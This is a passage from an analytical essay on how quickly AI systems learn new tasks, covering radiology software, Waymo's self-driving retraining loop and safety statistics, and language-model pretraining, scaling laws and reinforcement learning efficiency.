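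A saving like that is harder to achieve when a person has to check every result. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medicine, told Smithsonian Magazine that software can be more reliable on average than a skilled radiologist and still make mistakes a person would not. The radiologist then has to find the few wrong answers among many right ones. If that means reading each scan as carefully as before, the software saves little time, no matter how quickly it learned.

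A more direct test of learning speed would measure a program's accuracy at a hospital that supplied none of its training data, before and after retraining on a few hundred local scans. If accuracy recovered, the remaining delay would come mainly from labelling, approval and insurance. Better approval procedures would not be enough if accuracy stayed low, especially for rare diseases, because the software would still have more to learn.

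## Driving: learning when mistakes are costly and simulation is imperfect

Driving is the usual counterexample to AlphaZero, which became superhuman at chess within hours. By 2023, Alphabet's self-driving car company, Waymo, had worked on the problem for 14 years and had barely begun to carry passengers without a driver. Yet most teenagers learn to drive in a few dozen hours. Anyone who expects a general system to learn new jobs quickly has to explain why driving took so long.

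### Why a car can't practise like a chess program

Ted Sanders, an engineer who has worked at OpenAI, attributes AlphaZero's speed to two things that a computer can calculate easily: the position that follows from any move, and who has won. Their equivalents in driving are not easy to calculate. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Sanders and Ari Allyn-Feuer add that a car company has to gather driving experience with real fleets, which takes years and billions of dollars.

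A chess program can try a move and compute the resulting position. When a car merges in front of a lorry, the result depends on whether the lorry driver slows down, which a simulator can only estimate from how drivers have behaved before. If the estimate is wrong, the driving program learns to merge in a way that works only in the simulator.

The reward is hard to obtain too. Collisions are the clearest sign of bad driving, but they do too much harm for companies to collect many of them. Companies instead pay test drivers to take over when something looks wrong, and pay other people to label what the car should have noticed in the recordings, and extra chips don't speed up either job.

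Driving also has to be extremely reliable. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that people have taught apes, rats and goldfish to drive in a rudimentary way, and they treat driving as very easy compared with general intelligence. But those animals didn't have to drive for years without hurting anyone. By the benchmarks Waymo uses, human drivers in its cities are in an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles. A program that was in one every 50,000 miles would be about five times worse, yet it could still give flawless demonstrations for months.

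Such demonstrations misled a lot of forecasters. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list 31 predictions of when self-driving cars would arrive, made between 1940 and 2023, and mark 27 of them as too optimistic. The other four were still undecided. (Some of the 27 would count as correct if tests and pilot taxi services were enough.)

### The loop of deploying and retraining

A self-driving system improves in a loop:

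1. The company puts a trained version on the road, at first with a test driver.
2. The cars record what happens, and engineers look for situations that the program handled badly.
3. People label the recordings, and the company may send cars out to find more examples.
4. Engineers retrain the program on the larger dataset.
5. They test the new version, release it, and start again.

One huge batch of recordings is not enough, because a new version of the software drives differently and gets into different situations. If the old version always waited for a large gap before turning, its recordings contain few examples of what happens after a car takes a smaller one. Engineers have to put a version that takes smaller gaps on the road to learn how other drivers respond.

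Gathering feedback then takes up most of each round in the formula for training time. A company that went through 12 rounds, each with ten weeks of driving, labelling and testing and one week of training, would need 132 weeks. Chips that run ten times faster would cut the total only to about 121 weeks.

Waymo's trouble with school buses shows how long a round can last. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, documented Waymo cars driving past such buses in Atlanta and Austin. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* gives the later history. Waymo said it had finished installing corrective software on 17 November 2025, but most of the reported incidents happened after that date. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the fix had worked. Waymo's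 recall filing reported no collisions.

However much work the retraining took, it was still unclear a year later whether the cars had learned to obey the rule. A teenager learns the rule from one sentence in a handbook but needs practice to spot a half-hidden bus in traffic.

### Is the teenager a fair comparison?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote in 2023 that engineers had been teaching algorithms to drive for far longer than anyone teaches a teenager, and had still not succeeded. Critics object that this comparison ignores the years a teenager has already spent learning to see and move. One critic was willing to bet that a complete training run for a driving network is already shorter than the lessons a teenager needs to reach a similar level. On this view, the years engineers spent designing the system correspond to the evolution of the brain and, like evolution, should not count as time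 spent learning to drive.

The reply is that a driving program has to go out, gather data, retrain and go out again, and updating the weights was never the slow part of that cycle. Timing only the training run therefore understates how long the program takes to learn.

This reply is right about what a forecast needs, since a company that wants a system to learn a new job has to wait for the data as well as the computing. But it doesn't justify the essay's comparison of Waymo's 14 years with AlphaZero's nine hours. The nine hours cover one training run of a finished design and leave out decades of earlier work on game-playing programs. The 14 years include designing sensors, fitting out cars and changing methods. Waymo began three years before AlexNet's results led most researchers to use neural networks for recognising images.

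A fairer figure would be how long Waymo would need to train a new program from scratch with today's methods and recordings, as OpenAI did with Rerun for Dota 2. Training it would probably take a small fraction of 14 years, though the recordings took years of driving to collect.

The teenager also has to meet a lower standard. New drivers crash much more often than experienced ones, and the public tolerates this because each of them drives only one car and most soon improve. A company would soon lose its licence if it released thousands of cars that drove like new drivers.

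Unlike the teenager, a company can pool driving experience from many cars. One critic of the essay estimated that existing methods might need about 10,000 successive rounds of learning, each with many copies practising in parallel. At an hour per round, that would take just over a year. Sanders agreed with most of this but expected interaction with the real world to remain a serious bottleneck. It was one in driving, because nobody would allow many untrained copies onto public roads.

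Fleet size matters most for learning about rare situations. Early in 2026 Waymo was driving over 4 million miles a week. At that rate, a situation that arises once in 10 million miles comes up about every two and a half weeks. A test fleet covering 100,000 miles a week would encounter it about once in two years. Because a company can't run a large fleet until its cars are fairly safe, learning about rare situations is likely to start slowly and speed up as the fleet grows.

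### How many miles it takes to prove safety

Suppose that human driving leads to r deaths per mile. If a driverless car has the same rate, the chance that it covers n miles without a death is about e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as people, this chance must be no more than 5%, which gives

n = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

At 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the US rate in 2023, the car needs about 240 million miles without a death. Human driving has since become safer. The rate for 2025, the latest full year available, was 1.10, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026), so the proof now requires about 272 million miles.

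NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* estimates a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which would mean about 294 million miles. But the quarterly figures in NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* suggest rates tend to be lower in the first half of a year, so the 2025 figure is safer to use.

Kalra and Paddock made this reasoning well known in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for RAND, an American research institute. They concluded that test driving alone could not establish a car's safety before its release. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports their figure as 275 million miles, based on a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. Waymo now drives that far in under three days, and at 4 million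 miles a week it could cover 272 million in about 16 months. But it can drive that much only because it already carries passengers, so this kind of proof still comes after release.

A car exactly as safe as human drivers would fail the test 95% of the time, because about three deaths would be expected over the required distance. A car with a tenth of the human death rate would still fail about one time in four. If one death occurs, the required distance at the 2025 rate rises from 272 million miles to about 430 million.

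Showing a particular degree of improvement takes even longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) reports that RAND's model called for 5 billion miles to demonstrate a 20% improvement. The paper argues that such models rely on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are only a few crashes, and proposes a method for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes.

Deaths per mile is not quite the right measure either. Driverless Future objects that one crash can kill several people, so counting deaths exaggerates how often human drivers have fatal crashes. In the figures it cites, 35,091 people died in 32,166 crashes, so the death count is 9% higher. Waymo describes another error, which understates how often human drivers crash. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash per 200 miles driven, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. A company that counts every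 crash its cars are in should use the second figure for human drivers too.

Road miles need not be the only evidence that a car is safe. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* argues that everyone who builds a self-driving car takes many precautions, so it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to their existing confidence. For example, suppose that engineering tests justify 90% confidence that a car has a tenth of the human death rate, and the only alternative is that it has twice the human rate. After 100 million miles without a death, the confidence rises to almost 99%. This result depends on the initial 90% being justified, and a company has an incentive to choose a high figure.

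Simulation can provide some of that earlier confidence. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own program in their place. The program avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The 82% is more informative, because not speeding or driving drunk would be enough to avoid starting many of these crashes.

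The mileage needed to prove that a car is safe doesn't limit how fast it can learn. If a program learned to drive perfectly in an afternoon, its developer would still need 272 million miles to prove it this way. Slow approval is therefore weak evidence of slow learning, as it was in radiology. But learning does depend on measuring safety when engineers want to know whether last month's change made the cars safer. They can't wait for hundreds of millions of miles, so they have to learn from more frequent events, such as minor collisions and sudden braking, and hope that whatever reduces those also reduces deaths.

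### Waymo's record in late 2026

In February 2023 Waymo (2023) reported on its first million miles with nobody behind the wheel. By the end of June 2026 the total was 271.3 million, of which 92 million were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas:

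| Crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% |

Waymo's cars were in about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. They had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, perhaps because a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

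Waymo produces these comparisons itself, but publishes the underlying data, and journals have reviewed the method. The human average includes people in old cars, but a study with the insurer Swiss Re compared Waymo with people driving recent models and found 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo over 25 million miles.

Other limits matter more for judging how much of driving the system has learned. The comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars travel only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. A car can also request help from a person at a remote centre when a situation is confusing.

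The record doesn't settle the question of deaths. The 271.3 million miles are almost exactly what the formula requires at the 2025 rate, but the formula assumes no deaths, and Waymo's published figures combine deaths with serious injuries. Waymo itself considers its mileage too small to compare fatal crashes. Such crashes can also be hard to classify. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a car in Dallas struck a man, who was thrown against a Waymo in the opposite lane and died.

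Still, the 2023 claim by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders that Waymo was not yet driving at a human level is out of date. Waymo now appears to be much safer than the average driver on the roads it serves. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also doubted that AI drivers would match the cost of human drivers by 2043, and that question remains open. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1.53 million driverless rides in the state in September 2026, about 51,000 a day, with no passenger on nearly half of the miles.

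Several of Waymo's rivals dropped out. Uber gave up its own project in 2020 and Lyft did in 2021, Argo AI closed in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding its Cruise robotaxis in 2024. Among those that continued, Amazon's Zoox has opened a service in Las Vegas, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. Tesla began offering rides in Austin in 2025 with an employee in the car, and Baidu runs driverless taxis in China. Waymo's success therefore doesn't mean that any well-funded company could have learned to run driverless taxis in the same time.

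### Learned simulators and new cities

Engineers once built driving simulators by hand or replayed recordings. In a replay, the other cars repeat their recorded movements even if the simulated car brakes earlier or changes lanes. A learned simulator is a neural network that predicts what the sensors will pick up next, given what the car does, much as EfficientZero predicts the next screen of an Atari game. The British company Wayve described one called GAIA-1 in 2023. In February 2026, Waymo announced its own, based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive worlds. Engineers can take an ordinary street, add snow or a child running out from behind a van, and let the driving program practise the scene thousands of times.

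This makes practice much cheaper, but it only partly removes the problem Sanders described. A network that learns from recordings is likely to be most accurate about ordinary traffic and least accurate about the rare events the program most needs to practise. Training it on general video should help, since such video includes plenty of footage of floods and escaped animals that no test car has met. Someone still has to use observations from real roads to check that the simulated lorry driver brakes when a real one would.

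Developers are also trying to give the driving program itself more of the teenager's head start by adapting a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, to driving. EMMA, a research model that Waymo described in 2024, is based on Google's Gemini and uses camera images to plan a route through traffic. The training data for such a model already includes the rule about school buses, though the model may not apply it reliably.

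How much a trained system can carry over to a new place is easier to observe. In Phoenix, Waymo took its first public riders in 2017, with a test driver in the car, and opened a driverless service to everyone in 2020. Its recent openings went much faster:

| City | First public riders | Open to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | February 2026 | 4 August 2026 |
| Houston | February 2026 | 20 August 2026 |
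| San Diego and Tampa | 2 September 2026 | 14 October 2026 |

The dates for Dallas and Houston come from Waymo. On 8 July the company announced that it would soon remove the test drivers in San Diego, Tampa, Denver and Las Vegas. Less than two months later the public could ride in three of the four, bringing the service to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Waymo announced the October openings in *From the road* (2026). Later that month it added nearly 250 square miles in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

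The cars also seem to drive about equally well in all five areas in Waymo's data. Human drivers' rate of injury crashes varies more than threefold across these areas, from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's rate stays between 0.52 and 0.86. In Atlanta, where Waymo has driven the least, its rate is 0.81.

These dates leave out the mapping and supervised testing that came first, and they depend on permits and on how many cars Waymo had available. We also can't tell from them how much of the gain came from learned simulators or foundation models. A larger fleet and several more years of recordings could explain a good part of it.

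Waymo needed more than a decade to open its first city, but only weeks or months for the last stage in recent ones. A forecast based on the first city would be far too slow for later ones, but using only the later ones would ignore the decade of work that made them possible. For a general system, the important question is whether learning a new job is more like opening Waymo's first city or its fourteenth. Waymo's next planned cities include London and Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left and many rules differ, changes that a human driver from Phoenix usually adjusts to within days.

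## Language models: learning many subjects from text and checkable tasks

Go programs, Atari programs and driving systems each learned one kind of task. A language model uses a single set of weights to answer questions about contract law, write software and explain recipes, which makes it the closest existing case of broad learning. Developers train such models in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. Reinforcement learning then trains it on problems whose answers a computer can check, many of them in mathematics and programming. The model gets information at very different rates in the two stages.

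### Predicting the next word

Text can train a model as labelled photographs do, but nobody has to write the labels. Given the words "The sky is", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the actual next token serves as the correct label. The loss works as it does in image recognition.

If the next word in a text is "blue" and the model gave it a probability of 0.001%, the loss is about 11.5, and training strengthens the parts of the network that made "blue" more likely. A model predicts the last line of a worked chemistry problem better if it has learned some chemistry, so the single task of predicting text covers every subject people write about.

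A language model gets immediate feedback on each prediction because the next word is already in the training text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) describes DeepMind's Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Each update used 1.5 million tokens in the first half of training and 3 million in the second, so training took roughly 700,000 updates, about as many as AlphaZero made to learn chess.

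### A trillion words and a child's 100 million

Chinchilla was trained on about a trillion words of text. Someone who heard 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day would need 38,000 years to hear that many. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports that children need fewer than 100 million words, and that language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many and still do worse than people on many tests.

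*AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay on a Wellesley College website, concludes from this gap that language models are not on the way to general AI. It argues that a system so bad at learning lacks an important part of intelligence, and that the way language models are trained is fundamentally incompatible with learning a language from only millions of words. The essay also answers the objection that evolution gave people a kind of pretraining. The human genome holds only about 700 megabytes, and genes do not vary with the language a person speaks, so people more likely inherit an ability to learn than stored knowledge of language.

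The genome argument seems right, but the comparison of word counts confuses learning to talk, as a four-year-old has, with learning many subjects. A language model's training text also covers particle physics, Ming dynasty politics and tax law, often in dozens of languages, and no person has learned all of that from any number of words.

Companies also train commercial models on more text than the models need. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that about 20 tokens per weight gives the best result for a fixed training budget, but developers often use far more to get a small model that is cheap to run. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts current practice as high as 2,000 tokens per weight. Text has been cheap compared with computing, so companies had little reason to find out how little text would be enough.

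### What models learn from 100 million words

The BabyLM Challenge, an annual research contest, tests this directly. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports on 32 models. The rules limited training to about ten passes over the text, because no child hears the same conversation hundreds of times.

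The models did well at grammar, so the Wellesley essay is wrong about that, at least. One test checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical one, and some entries' results were comparable to those of a version of Meta's Llama with 70 billion weights. Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025) likewise found that models from the previous year's contest had learned a wide range of grammatical constructions, including hard ones. Many of these models learn by filling in hidden words instead of, or as well as, predicting the next one, but that is a modest change to the usual method.

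Other abilities lagged behind:

- On GLUE, which tests comprehension, the models scored below both people and the large Llama model.
- On a test of basic world knowledge, they scored under 60%, where guessing would give about 50%.
- On a test of conversational norms, such as whether a reply is relevant, a study from the contest's workshop found them well short of children.
- They could not reliably learn from examples in their input. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the parts of a network needed for this form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, roughly 20 to 40 times a child's intake.

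The last result matters most for how fast a general system can learn. In-context learning is the fastest kind of learning these models do, and so far it has appeared only after a long first stage of training that requires a lot of data.

Progress in the contest has been uneven. No entry in the 100-million-word category beat the organisers' baseline, which was based on the previous year's winner. On language tasks, the best entry scored 58.4 and the best baseline scored 63.0. The same baseline design scored 57.3 when trained on 10 million words, so ten times as much text added 5.7 points. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) reports that 18 teams entered the first Chinese contest in 2026. Gap-filling models won all three of its categories.

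Children also see what people are talking about and get replies when they speak, which might explain why they need fewer words. The contest has tested both. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that no model that learned from a teacher model's feedback beat the text-only models, and none that learned from images as well as text beat the baselines. This is weak evidence, because few teams entered those categories (only one entered the image category in 2025), and the feedback came from a chatbot marking short stories, which is very different from a parent replying to a child.

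### The scaling law

DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text to find out how each affects the loss. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* summarises the results in one formula:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

- L is the average loss per token on text the model has not seen.
- N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, because text is partly unpredictable. Nobody can reliably complete "Bob's favourite colour is" without knowing Bob.
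- A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from having a model of limited size.
- B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from having a limited amount of text.
- A, B, a and b are constants chosen to fit the measurements.

Halving the data term, B/Dᵇ, requires multiplying D by 2^(1/b). The DeepMind paper gives b as 0.28, so halving the term would take about twelve times as much text.

That figure is probably too high. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a published chart and found that the formula with DeepMind's constants fitted them badly. DeepMind's team had rounded b, and its fitting program had stopped too early, which the team confirmed. The corrected value of b is 0.366. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) re-read the same chart more precisely and also found that the original margin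 of error was far too narrow. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) and *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) fitted the formula to other collections of text.

| Estimate | b | Text needed to halve the data term |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, as published | 0.28 | 11.9 times as much |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.353 | 7.1 times |
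| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.366 | 6.7 times |
| Qin and colleagues | 0.435 | 4.9 times |

With Besiroglu's constants, Chinchilla's loss is 1.82 + 0.08 + 0.08, or about 1.97 (the terms shown are rounded). Training the model on 9.3 trillion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion would halve the last term but lower the total by only 2%.

However, a small difference in loss can come with a large difference in exam scores. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, used the same amount of computing as Chinchilla but had four times as many weights and was trained on about a quarter as much text. By the same formula, its loss should be only about 0.02 higher. Yet on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60.0% and Chinchilla 67.6%.

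The law implies that learning from text slows down. Each further halving of the data term takes 6.7 times as much text, and the model should grow by the same factor. Training compute is roughly proportional to model size times the amount of text, so it rises about 44-fold. Kim, Kotha and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining compute grows fourfold a year and web text grows 3% a year. At those rates, compute would grow 44-fold in under three years, but text would take 64 years to grow 6.7-fold. A developer that already uses most of the available text can't add much more of it, as the law requires for further gains.

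But the law describes one training method, one collection of text and a single reading of each token. Better methods change its constants, just as better networks cut the computation needed to match AlexNet by a factor of 44. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* examines public contests to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and attributes most of the gains between 2024 and 2026 to using fewer operations. Cleaner or more instructive text also helps.

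*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the law fitted DeepMind's runs well but predicted larger runs less accurately as the gap in computing between the fitted and predicted runs grew. The law is therefore a reasonable guide to what the next tenfold increase in computing would bring with today's methods, but a poor basis for claims about how much text a model needs in principle.

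### Getting more from the same text

As text runs short, researchers have started studying how extra computing can substitute for new text. The obvious way is to train on the same text again. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites an earlier finding that up to four passes are almost as good as new text, after which the gains shrink quickly.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues looked for better uses of the computing. They gave their models only 200 million tokens. With the usual settings, too many passes or too many weights made the models memorise the text, and the loss went up. They made three changes:

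1. They increased weight decay, a penalty on large weights like the last term in AlphaGo Zero's loss, to as much as 30 times its usual strength. Bigger models then kept improving, towards an estimated limit of 3.43.
2. They trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. Three models with 300 million weights each already beat the 3.43 limit, and the estimated limit for very many was 3.27 after tuning.
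3. They combined larger models with more of them. They estimate that the usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the result, even with unlimited computing.

A single small model could then learn from a group of eight and keep 83% of the group's advantage. In a separate test, the team trained an existing model further on mathematical text. A group of models trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens did better than the standard method with 73 billion.

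Averaging suits a developer who is short of time, because the models can train in parallel. Repeated passes have to run one after another, so the 214 passes in Min's example would take 22.6 years.

Others have reported similar savings. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) describes a group of models with 18 billion weights in total that learned as much from 100 million tokens as a standard model does from a billion. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) had another language model rewrite each document up to 32 times, which helped as much as having 1.48 times as much original text. Inserting explanations between the parts of a document raised this figure to 1.80. The model doing the rewriting had learned from far more text, so part of the gain may come from that text, although the researchers expect the method could also work without such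 a model.

It is unclear how much of this will carry over to the largest models. Qin and colleagues measured how much new text would give the same benefit as repeated or paraphrased text, using models with 14 to 600 million weights. The benefit levels off sooner in larger models. At 20 tokens per weight, their formula implies that repetition can add at most the equivalent of four times the original text for a model with 600 million weights, and about 0.6 times for one with 70 billion. The second estimate is an extrapolation to a model about a hundred times larger than any they tested. They also didn't test averaging.

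Savings of five to ten times are small next to a gap of 1,000 to 10,000, but researchers found them within about a year of serious work, using small amounts of text. The gap in Atari was 500-fold in 2015 and had mostly closed six years later, so the present gap reflects what developers have had reason to optimise more than it reflects a fixed limit.

### Learning from right and wrong answers

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text the way people would, including their mistakes. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards trains it to solve problems correctly. The model writes out its reasoning and gives an answer. A program then compares the answer with the known solution or, if the answer is code, runs it against tests. If 4 of 16 attempts at a problem succeed, training makes the tokens in those 4 more likely and the tokens in the other 12 less likely.

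This resembles learning Go from wins and losses, and it has the same attraction, because the model can discover methods that were not in its training text. But a pass or a fail carries very little information. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, set out this argument in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). ("RL" is short for reinforcement learning.) The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a related point on the website of the Dwarkesh Podcast. If a model has a probability p of getting an answer right, the most it can learn from each result, in bits, is

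−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A model that sees the correct answer instead can learn up to −log₂ p bits.

| Chance of success | Told only pass or fail | Shown the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 3.3 bits |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 6.6 bits |
| 0.1% | 0.01 bits | 10 bits |

A model that almost always fails learns almost nothing from another failure. This is one reason reinforcement learning works much better after pretraining, which makes the model succeed often enough to learn.

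Ord also counts the tokens used in each attempt. In pretraining, a model gets about 3 bits from every token for most of the run. In reinforcement learning, it may write 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it gets one bit. Ord guesses that an attempt at a task that takes a person an hour and a half uses about a million tokens. The information per token is then lower than in pretraining by a factor of tens of thousands to millions. Longer tasks would reduce it further. Ord cites the writer Steve Newman's point that a model practising on month-long projects would get only one bit from each month of work.

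Ord mentions some weaknesses in this argument. The figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and real training may fall short of them by different amounts. A designer can give partial credit, which carries more than one bit. And much of the information in web text is useless, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment.

Patel also thinks the bits from reinforcement learning are more useful. They bear directly on whether the model can do the task, and they teach it to recover from its own mistakes, a skill that finished texts seldom show. Developers can also keep the success rate near 50% by choosing problems of suitable difficulty, which self-play does automatically.

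AlphaZero became superhuman at chess within hours, even though the result of each game (a win, a draw or a loss) gave it at most about 1.6 bits of information. It could generate games easily, and its search also supplied a target for every move. Language models have no equally good source of step-by-step feedback, and Patel points to the difficulties the Chinese company DeepSeek had in creating one for its reasoning model, R1.

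The shortage of information greatly increases the computing a general system needs, but only sometimes slows its learning. Ten thousand copies working on month-long projects would produce up to 10,000 bits a month. Each round would still take a month, and somebody would have to supply 10,000 projects with results a computer can check. Patel's example of an entrepreneur starting a second company suggests another solution. She learned from everything she saw while running her first company, and very little of what she knows comes from whether it succeeded. A system that could learn this way would not depend on the final result.

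### What more reinforcement learning buys

Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* uses charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model, on a school mathematics competition. Letting the model write 100 times as much before answering raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Training it with 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much training. A later chart of o1 and its successor o3 shows a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training.

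These gains were cheap at first because companies started with so little reinforcement learning. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase might raise the total training cost from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. By July 2025, a chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had used as much computing for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. From there, another tenfold increase would multiply the total training cost by 5.5. Ord estimates that an improvement like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much reinforcement learning, which nobody could afford.

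Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the evidence is thin. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the o1 charts, and Ord's slopes are based on only a few data points. Better methods also change the slope. In one comparison at much smaller scales, an improved method gained more than twice as much as an older one from the same increase in computing.

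Epoch AI adds that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls quickly. In April 2025, one OpenAI model needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of a set of hard mathematics problems. In December, a newer one needed about 5 million for the same result, at roughly a third of the cost.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), the study behind Epoch AI's comparison of methods, appears to be one of a growing number that treat this kind of training as predictable. It found that the success rate follows an S-shaped curve as computing increases tenfold at a time, rising slowly, then steeply, then levelling off at a ceiling. A slope measured in the steep part, as Ord's probably was, would overestimate the gains near the ceiling. The curves are based on 1,000 held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems, so they show how well a model learns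 one type of task but don't show whether it improves at others.

Ord expected at most one more jump in reasoning ability after GPT-5 that needed little extra compute. Models have kept improving quickly at long software tasks in 2026, so the poor returns in the o1 charts did not stop progress. But outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from more reinforcement learning, better methods, longer answers or better pretraining.

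### Does breadth slow learning down?

Learning many subjects at once could help if what a model learns in one is useful in another, or hurt if the subjects compete for the same weights. In reinforcement learning on games, it mostly hurt. Ord recalls that DeepMind hoped its Atari program would use what it had learned in one game to learn others faster, but found that training on one game usually interfered with learning the next.

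Comparing two DeepMind language models, Gopher and Chinchilla, suggests that one general change to pretraining can improve many subjects together. Chinchilla differed mainly in having fewer weights and more training text, although DeepMind also changed how it splits text into tokens, which helped represent mathematics and chemistry. Chinchilla scored higher than Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects, the same in two and lower in four. The four included college mathematics and formal logic, where an answer depends on several correct steps in a row. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of breadth, because both models were trained on text about a wide range of subjects.

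Small experiments with two languages are better controlled. *Bringing Up a Bilingual BabyLM* describes models trained on matched collections of 100 million words in either one language or two. Machine translation kept the content comparable, a control that is impossible with children because researchers can't randomly assign them to bilingual homes. The bilingual models did about as well as the monolingual models on grammar and meaning in the first language, and were also strong in the second.

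*Learning from Child-directed Speech in Two-language Scenarios* (2026) trained models on text collections of at most 10 million tokens each. Training on English and French together improved the models' ability to judge whether one sentence follows from another, with the largest gain in French. Wikipedia text was better for tasks about meaning, while speech addressed to children was better for grammar in models that learned a single language.

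These results count against the idea that breadth always slows learning. But learning is easier to share between two languages, which describe the same world, than between subjects with less in common, such as chemistry and contract law.

It is harder to say whether reinforcement learning in mathematics and code makes a model better at anything else. Ord hypothesizes that it improves a model's performance on the tasks developers choose but has little effect on most others, because each attempt provides so few bits of information. Pretraining, by contrast, covered thousands of subjects nobody had in mind, so new models in the years of GPT-3 and GPT-4 had abilities their developers had not looked for.

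Patel offers a possible example from within programming, where models that excel at coding competitions still leave foreseeable bugs in larger projects. This may be because the reward is the same for a generally sound approach and a trick that suits one type of problem. According to Epoch AI, much of the effort after o3 went into extending reinforcement learning to new areas. This is consistent with Patel's example, since developers would have less reason to do so if training in mathematics had already carried over.

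Some of what a model learns from mathematics, such as checking a result or abandoning an approach that isn't working, should be useful in other subjects. To test this directly, researchers could train three copies of one pretrained model with equal computing, one on mathematics, one on code and one on additional ordinary text, and then compare them on legal analysis or planning. If the copies trained on mathematics and code did better, a developer could expect to teach a model many professions by training it on a few checkable subjects. If they improved only in their own subjects, each profession would need its own tasks and its own way of checking answers.

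Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether broad ability needs many specialised parts. Pretraining supports Yudkowsky's view that it doesn't, because one simple method produced a model with some competence in nearly every subject people write about. Reinforcement learning looks more like what Hanson described, because engineers build tasks and tests for one field after another. Development time for that stage could grow with the number of fields a system has to master, even if each training run takes only days.

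## Unfamiliar puzzle games: a general model learning new rules

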